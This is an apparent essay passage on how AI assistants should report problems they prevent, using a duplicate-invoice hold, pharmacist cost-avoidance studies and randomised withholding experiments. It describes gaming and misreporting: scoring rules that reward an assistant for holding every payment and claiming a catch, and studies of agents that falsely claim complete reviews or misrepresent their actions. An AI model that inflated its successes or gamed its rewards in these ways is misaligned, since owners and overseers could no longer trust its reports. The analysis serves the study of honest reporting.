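The announcement breaks both limits. It makes the largest claim but discloses the least, because an owner who reads it may not realise that a payment is waiting for a decision. If the invoice was genuine, the owner is pleased about a mistake that leaves the supplier unpaid. The notice with the reason would have let an owner who had ordered twice spot the mistake at once.

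A claim about harm such as "You would probably have lost some of this money" is harder to judge. It might help an owner who is wondering whether to keep automatic holds switched on, and it passes the accuracy test if the assistant has grounds for "probably". Whether it passes the no-credit test depends on where it appears. It is relevant in the settings menu, where the owner is making that decision, but if the assistant attaches it to every held payment, it mostly reminds the owner to be grateful.

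Blame is similarly difficult to handle. "You nearly paid this twice" makes the assistant look good by making the owner look careless. But an owner who did enter the same invoice twice would need to know, since they might do it again where nothing checks for duplicates.

### How users might take a boast

An assistant that exaggerates may harm itself in the long run, because its reports stop being informative. Suppose an assistant holds 100 payments, 40 of which are duplicates. If it claims a saving for all 40 and mistakenly for 5 others, 40 of its 45 claims (89%) are true. If it claims a saving for every payment it holds, only 40% of its claims are true, and the owner learns nothing from a claim beyond the fact that the payment was held. An owner who discovers this has good reason to discount the 40 true claims too.

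But that takes a while, and some owners will never discover it. They would have to check old holds against the supplier's records, which is the kind of work they gave the assistant to do. In the meantime, an assistant that exaggerates may well get better ratings than a truthful one.

Users may also judge the assistant's motives, as supervisors judged their employees' motives in the studies by Grant, Parker and Collins. A user who suspects that a message is meant to sell something may give the assistant less credit for the same hold. The analogy is loose because a user may attribute the motive to the company behind the assistant.

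An experiment could compare a notice that gives the reason for holding a payment with one that announces a saving. The announcement might well earn more gratitude after a correct hold. But after a mistaken one, the owner would learn that the assistant had delayed a genuine payment and taken credit for saving money. The experiment would need to include mistaken holds as well as correct ones to measure how that affects trust.

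### Why exaggeration pays

Some security programs display a running count of the threats they have blocked. The count may be correct and still mislead, because people will naturally read each threat as a harm they would have suffered. If one web page tries to load 20 advertising trackers and the program counts each of them, an afternoon's reading could produce a total in the hundreds. The total also never goes down, so it looks more impressive over time even if the program has become less useful.

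*Scareware*, the fraudulent version, is software that reports invented or exaggerated faults to frighten people into paying for a repair. It succeeds partly because customers can't easily tell afterwards that the danger was false. Their computer works normally once they have paid, just as it would if the software had removed a real infection. The lack of visible problems, which makes real protection easy to overlook, also makes worthless protection seem effective.

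An assistant's maker doesn't have to intend any deception to end up with exaggerated reports. Developers train many assistants by scoring their behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more common, so a careless scoring rule can make finding problems pay. Imagine a rule that gives the assistant one point for each duplicate it reports catching and takes one away for each complaint about a mistaken hold. If only a quarter of the owners affected by a mistaken hold complain, holding a payment that is certainly genuine earns on average

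$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75 \text{ points.}$$

The highest-scoring policy would be to hold every payment and report each one as a catch.

The owner's interests point to a very different policy. On the earlier assumptions, stopping a real duplicate saves the owner £120 on average, which is £1,200 multiplied by a half and then by a fifth. If a mistaken hold costs £10, holding a payment is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a duplicate satisfies

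$$120p > 10(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{13} \approx 8\%.$$

The maker would have to raise the penalty for a complaint from one point to about 4.3 for the scoring rule to favour placing holds only above that level. That figure assumes owners keep complaining at the same rate, but they may complain less if the assistant tells them it has just saved them £1,200. It would be safer to award the point only after the supplier confirms the duplicate, so that the assistant gets no credit for its own description of the event.

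The scoring rule should also give no points for catching a duplicate that the assistant entered itself.

### Showing what a paid service is worth

A maker can reasonably object that this is too strict. People have to decide whether to keep paying for an assistant, and they can't do that sensibly if it never mentions what it has done for them. The objection matters more as makers sell assistants that act on their own initiative. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI made proactive personal assistants called dots available worldwide on several paid ChatGPT plans in December 2026. The announcement called them "remarkably capable", and a subscriber might fairly ask for some evidence of that.

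The objection is right that users have an interest in knowing what a service is worth. A yearly summary can pass the no-credit test, because an owner deciding whether to renew would want the information even if they felt no gratitude. But the maker also wants the owner to renew, so it has a reason to choose flattering figures.

Suppose an assistant held three payments of £1,200 each during the year. One was a duplicate. The other two were genuine and reached the supplier two days late, and the annoyed supplier phoned the owner. The assistant's maker could describe this as "£3,600 protected", which is true only in the sense that the assistant held that much. A fair summary would report the duplicate and the two delays together, with equal prominence, so that the owner could weigh the subscription price against what the assistant actually did.

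The assistant's summary of its own successes would be fairer still if the owner could check it against somebody else's records. For example, the maker could link the duplicate to the supplier's confirmation that it had billed twice. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) already gives similar advice about purchases, telling users that their approval alone doesn't confirm an order and that they should check the merchant's confirmation after checkout.

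Timing matters too. A summary that arrives on the same date every year, whether the year was good or bad, is easier to trust than one that appears when the owner opens the cancellation page. An offer to upgrade doesn't belong beside a warning about a held payment, because the owner is worried then and can't judge the price well.

A truthful summary of the duplicate check would be dull for most users. Of the 100,000 in the earlier example, 99,800 would read that it had found nothing. An assistant's maker will be tempted to add the number of payments checked or the total sum "monitored". Those figures show that the check was running, which is worth knowing, but not that it prevented anything.

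OpenAI's rule against selling includes a useful example. A user on the free plan, who is short of money and mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails, mentions that they are curious about upgrading. The approved reply compares the two plans and adds that the free one may still suit them. By the same standard, an owner who has had three quiet years and checks every invoice by hand anyway should be able to conclude from the yearly summary that they don't need the assistant.

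## How to estimate and report an averted problem

To report truthfully on an invoice it held, an assistant has to first estimate what would probably have happened to the money if it had let the payment go through, and then allow for the chance that the hold was a mistake.

### Putting a figure on one hold

Imagine that the invoice is certainly a duplicate and that the owner's bank has no duplicate check of its own. The owner might have spotted the payment and cancelled it in time, so there is a 90% chance that it would have gone through. If it had, there is a 20% chance that the owner would never have recovered the money. The *expected loss averted* is the average loss that holds like this one prevent:

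$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times £1{,}200 = £216.$$

"Saved you £1,200" overstates this estimate more than fivefold. The rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The previous section's figure of £108 was lower mainly because it assumed that half of all duplicates would never have led to a second payment.

If $q$ is the probability that the invoice really is a duplicate, and a mistaken hold costs £10 as before, the expected benefit of the hold is

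$$£216\,q - £10\,(1-q).$$

This comes to about £193 when $q$ is 0.9 and about £35 when $q$ is 0.2, so an assistant can be right to act on a mere suspicion. At the lower value, it can truthfully report "I held this because it might be a duplicate", but claiming "I caught a duplicate" would usually be false.

Even the expected loss of £216 would be a strange figure to report to an owner for one payment, because nobody would have lost exactly that amount. If the invoice is a duplicate, there is a 10% chance that the payment would never have gone out, a 72% chance that it would have gone out and been refunded, and an 18% chance that the owner would have lost the whole £1,200. The most accurate short report is probably "If this had gone out, you would probably have had to ask for a refund." Expected losses make more sense when added up over many held payments.

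Such a total still needs a range, because the assistant may have little idea how often suppliers refuse refunds. If the chance of not recovering the money could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the expected loss on this invoice is between £54 and £540.

### How hospital pharmacists value the errors they catch

Hospital pharmacists have dealt with the same problem for more than twenty years. They ask doctors to change prescriptions that look wrong, and then have to show managers what this was worth. *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model* (Nesbit, 2001) covers a year of this work at a large American teaching hospital. For each intervention, the method multiplies an assigned probability that the patient would otherwise have come to harm by the cost of treating that harm. The estimated total for 4,959 interventions was $488,436, or about $98 each.

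In *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital*, Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues (2014) applied the same scale to every intervention that pharmacists recorded at a hospital site in Cork, Ireland, in 2012. The last column is the number of interventions multiplied by the score.

| Chance of harm | Score | Example | Interventions | Implied harms averted |
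|---|---|---|---|---|
| None expected | 0 | Switching to a similar drug only because it is cheaper | 840 | 0 |
| Very low | 0.01 | The hospital's chart omits a bone drug that the patient takes regularly | 683 | 7 |
| Low | 0.1 | An antibiotic twice a day when the recommended dose is three times | 1,514 | 151 |
| Medium | 0.4 | A full dose of the diabetes drug metformin despite poor kidney function | 1,101 | 440 |
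| High | 0.6 | The heart drug amiodarone added to digoxin without lowering the digoxin dose | 119 | 71 |

There were 4,257 interventions, but the scale implies that they averted about 670 harms. At €1,057 per harm, a figure taken from German hospitals, that comes to €708,221 in avoided costs. The pharmacists' time cost €81,942, so the hospital avoided €8.64 in costs for each euro it spent.

Two thirds of that total comes from the "medium" row, so the total depends heavily on that row's 0.4. If the same 1,101 interventions had scored "low", the total would have been about half as large. Gallagher and colleagues had no group of patients whose errors went uncorrected, so they couldn't check whether 40% of such patients came to harm. The scale also doesn't account for severity, so a rash and a cardiac arrest would cost the same €1,057.

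An intervention also averts nothing if the doctor ignores it. The Cork records showed that doctors had accepted 1,275 interventions and rejected 61, but most of the rest had no recorded outcome. Counting only the known acceptances cuts the return to €2.59 per euro. That figure is probably too low, because doctors accepted 95% of the interventions with a known outcome. Later studies using the scale avoid this problem by counting only accepted interventions, as *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* did in the Netherlands and *Evaluating the economic impact of clinical pharmacist interventions* did in Qatar.

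The return was also high because the Cork costs covered only the 22.5 minutes assumed for an average intervention, and not the time spent reading charts that turned out to be fine. Nesbit's study counted whole salaries and got a return of 3.1 to 1. An assistant's maker could similarly understate the computing time its duplicate check uses by counting only the payments it held and leaving out the thousands it let through.

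### Who does the scoring

A common worry about these estimates is that the people who catch errors also judge how bad the errors were. In the Cork study, the lead author scored all the interventions instead of leaving this to the pharmacists who had made them, and two academic pharmacists who rescored a sample of 100 mostly agreed with the scores. But all three scorers were pharmacists, and their profession stood to gain from a high figure.

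*Medication-related problems identified by community pharmacists* (Collins, Hu and colleagues, 2023) suggests how much self-scoring can matter. In two Australian trials, pharmacists in local pharmacies reviewed people's medicines and rated the severity of each problem they found. An independent pharmacist then rated the same problems from the notes. In the first trial, the reviewing pharmacists rated 28.0% of 354 problems "High", roughly meaning that the patient would have needed hospital care. The independent pharmacist gave that rating to 0.6%. In the second trial, however, the independent pharmacist's average rating was slightly higher than the reviewing pharmacists'. The reviewing pharmacists had also met the patients and knew more about them, so some of the gap in the first trial may reflect better information.

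Fixing the values in advance doesn't remove the problem completely. Rech, Gurnani and colleagues (2021), in *PHarmacist Avoidance or Reductions in Medical Costs in CRITically Ill Adults*, asked 215 intensive-care pharmacists in the United States to log their own interventions under 38 categories, each with a method of valuing it. Preventing a "major" adverse drug event was valued at about $3,350 on average and preventing a "minor" one at about $410, so the pharmacist's choice of label could change the claimed savings eightfold. The pharmacists appeared to avoid $9.60 of costs for every dollar of salary. When Rech and colleagues counted only the five categories with the best evidence, this fell to $3.30.

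Many studies leave out the probability of harm. *Methods used to attribute costs avoided from pharmacist interventions in acute care* (2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that only 18 mentioned it. The others in effect assumed that every error would have caused harm, which is the same mistake as reporting "Saved you £1,200". Patanwala, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Proposed guidance on cost-avoidance studies in pharmacy practice*, call studies of this type "low-level evidence", suitable mainly for planning a proper trial.

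A mixed panel is a partial remedy. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital*, three clinical pharmacists, an academic pharmacist and a family doctor scored each intervention, and the analysis used the middle score. This limits the influence of any one generous rater, but it can't correct a belief that all five share, for instance that doctors rarely catch such errors themselves.

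### Leaving some cases alone at random

A maker with many users can replace much of this judgement with a measurement. Whenever the assistant flags a case, meaning that it finds something it would normally act on, a random draw decides whether it acts or lets events run their course. Suppose this happens over 10,000 flagged cases:

| | Cases | Went wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 500 | 30 | 6% |
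| Acted on | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |

Because chance alone decided which cases the assistant left alone, the 6% is a fair estimate of what would have happened to the others. Without the assistant, about 570 of the 9,500 would have gone wrong, and 95 did. The assistant therefore averted about

$$9{,}500 \times (0.06 - 0.01) = 475$$

problems. A counter of interventions would show 9,500, which is twenty times as many.

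If "went wrong" includes late payments to genuine suppliers as well as lost money, the 475 already accounts for the late payments the holds caused. It also accounts for every backup, such as the bank's check and the owner's vigilance, so no one has to guess how well they work. But because the estimate is an average, the owner can't use it to tell whether Tuesday's hold was one of the 475. The assistant could honestly add to a notice only that about one hold in twenty prevents a problem.

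The estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on only 30 bad outcomes among the 500 cases left alone. The 95% range is roughly 280 to 670. Halving its width would require leaving about 2,000 cases alone. That would also allow more harm, because the assistant would have to let about 100 preventable problems happen, compared with about 25 of the 30 in the original group.

Payment companies face this difficulty with fraud, because once a program has blocked a suspicious payment, nobody can see whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes adding randomness to the live system at the payments company Stripe to measure how well its programs work and to collect unbiased data for training new ones.

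The draw can use different rates for different cases. A maker could let through one in ten flagged payments under £20 and one in a hundred between £20 and £100. In the analysis, each small payment let through would represent ten flagged payments, and each larger one a hundred. If the maker never lets through a payment above £100, the experiment gives no direct evidence about those payments, and the maker has to rely on judgement again for the £1,200 invoice.

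### Consent, and when withholding is wrong

An owner who has switched on automatic holds expects the assistant to use them. If it silently lets a suspected duplicate through to gather statistics, it breaks that expectation, however small the sum. The maker should therefore ask users for consent beforehand, in a plain question rather than a clause deep in the terms of service. The question should state how often the assistant will skip a hold, the largest sum at risk, and that the maker will refund any loss. The assistant can't announce each case when it happens, because the owner would then intervene and spoil the comparison.

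People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. If most volunteers are tidy, they will catch more of the duplicates themselves, and the experiment will underestimate how much the holds help disorganized users. The maker can report results separately for tidy and disorganized users, but those results will cover only the people who took part.

Some cases should be excluded even with consent. The owner can accept a risk to their own £15, but not the risk that an employee's wages go to the wrong account. An assistant also shouldn't let a problem happen when the harm would be permanent or serious, such as a wrong dose of medicine or the deletion of someone's only copy of a document. The maker has no good reason to keep letting problems happen once it has a precise enough estimate.

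For some tasks, the assistant can learn part of what would have happened if it hadn't stepped in, and still prevent the harm. It could leave a duplicate payment in the queue until a minute before the bank's deadline, then hold it only if the owner hasn't cancelled it. Over many cases, this would show how often owners catch duplicates themselves, but not how often a bank would block them or a supplier would refund them.

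Another approach is to randomise who gets the service. *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence* reports a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which groups of patients move from standard care to the new service one at a time, in random order. Standard care already included a pharmacist, and nobody had to knowingly leave a dangerous prescription uncorrected. Four assessors scored the errors left at discharge without knowing which care the patient had received, which also avoids much of the problem with self-scoring.

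A maker could introduce a new duplicate check in the same way. If 50,000 randomly chosen users got the check six months after everyone else, about 50 of them would lose money to a duplicate during the wait, at the earlier rate of 1 in 500 a year. The maker could compare that number with the losses among users who already had the check. The 50 losses would be as real as those in the withholding experiment, but few makers can release a feature to everybody at once anyway, and no assistant would have ignored a problem it had seen.

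### Whether an assistant can do the estimating

The assistant is the obvious candidate to write the report, but recent research on *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, gives reason for caution. Most of this research concerns agents' accounts of what they did, which should be easier to get right than accounts of what would have happened if they had done nothing.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five kinds of file-review task, such as checking a billing service for security faults, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. The researchers then compared the final reports with a full record of each agent's actions, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even under this lenient rule, agents missed at least one file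 in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Together, these two outcomes made up 59% to 96% of incomplete runs, depending on the model.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. When the researchers required some of the models to delegate work to other agents, coverage improved, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

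These tasks were deliberately demanding, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying the rates to all agents' work. Comparing one invoice with last week's payments is a much shorter job than reading a whole collection of files. But a claim like "I checked all 340 payments you made this year" is closer to the ones they tested, and an owner who relies on it may stop checking the payments.

Developers know about the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *system cards*, which report its tests of its models, score the Claude 5 models on false claims of completion. The card for Opus 5, one of these models, acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. In 2025, OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that rewarded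 attempts for looking successful. It reported some improvement after rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Complaints from users show similar failures outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misrepresented its own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file that it hadn't. This figure doesn't show how often agents do this, because it is a share of complaints rather than of all tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 339 false or unsupported claims, some about success and others about what the agent had observed or what its evidence showed. It started from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted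 the fault, so it omits false claims that nobody challenged. A false claim of prevention is especially likely to go unchallenged because the user has no file to open and no failed program to run.

Agents can also misjudge the results of their own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines research papers written by AI agents, describes a 2025 test, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cites a finding that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict. An assistant that has decided an invoice is a duplicate might similarly defend holding it, though none of this research tested that.

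It seems safest to divide the work. The payment software can record the invoice number, the amount and the time of the hold, and the maker can supply the rates from a randomised trial. The assistant then only has to put these into a sentence. A status line telling the owner that the duplicate check is running should also come from a record of what ran.

If the assistant supplies a probability, the maker can test it. Suppose the assistant holds 200 invoices and gives each a 90% chance of being a duplicate. About 180 should turn out to be duplicates when the suppliers reply. If only 120 do, the assistant should be reporting about 60%. This test works because somebody can find out later whether an invoice was a duplicate. It can't show whether a particular duplicate would have cost the owner money. The maker also benefits from a high figure, so an outside auditor should be able to repeat the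 calculation.

### Notices, logs and digests

An *immediate notice* interrupts the user, a *log* stays unread until the user opens it, and a *periodic digest* arrives on a fixed schedule. The right choice depends on how much is at stake, how long the user has to reverse the action, and whether the problem recurs. No experiment described here compares the three, so the following recommendations are based on reasoning.

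| Form | When it fits | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | A lot is at stake, or the user has little time to reverse the action | "I've put the £1,200 payment on hold. Invoice 4471 has the same number as one you paid on 3 March. If it's a separate order, release it by 4 pm and the supplier will still be paid today." |
| Log entry | Little is at stake and the user can reverse the action at any time | "10 March, 10:15. Changed the postcode on invoice 212 to match your address book. Undo." |
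| Periodic digest | Small problems recur, and the pattern is more useful than any one of them | "I corrected 14 addresses in June. Nine came from your old customer list, so updating it would prevent most of these." |

These forms work best together. Every unasked action should have a log entry, because the owner may need to find it months later, for example when a supplier asks why a payment was late. The notice can then be short and link to the entry. The digest's totals can come from the log, so an owner who doubts them can check them there.

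Sometimes the three considerations conflict. If the assistant blocks a fake invoice for £9,000, it should tell the owner straight away, because the fraudster may telephone next. A log entry isn't enough, even though the owner has nothing to reverse. A wrong postcode is trivial, but if the assistant corrects the same one for the third time in a month, it should mention the source of the error in the next digest. If the assistant can't reverse an action, it should offer to take it rather than act unasked, because a report afterwards would come too late for the owner to do anything about it.

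A claim about what would have happened fits better in a digest than in a notice, since the owner may use the digest to decide whether to keep the holds. The assistant could write in the digest, "I held two payments this quarter. The supplier confirmed that one of them, for £1,200, was a duplicate. I don't know whether your bank would have stopped it." If the maker has run a randomised trial, the assistant can add, "Across all users, about one hold in 20 prevents a problem." Those sentences would pass the three tests in the previous section, as long as the assistant gives the other hold the same space.

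The assistant should also correct its reports as it learns more. On the day of the hold, it can only log the invoice as a possible duplicate. When the supplier replies, the assistant should change the entry to "confirmed duplicate" or to "genuine, paid two days late". A digest should list unconfirmed holds separately, so that they don't count as successes just because the owner never followed them up.
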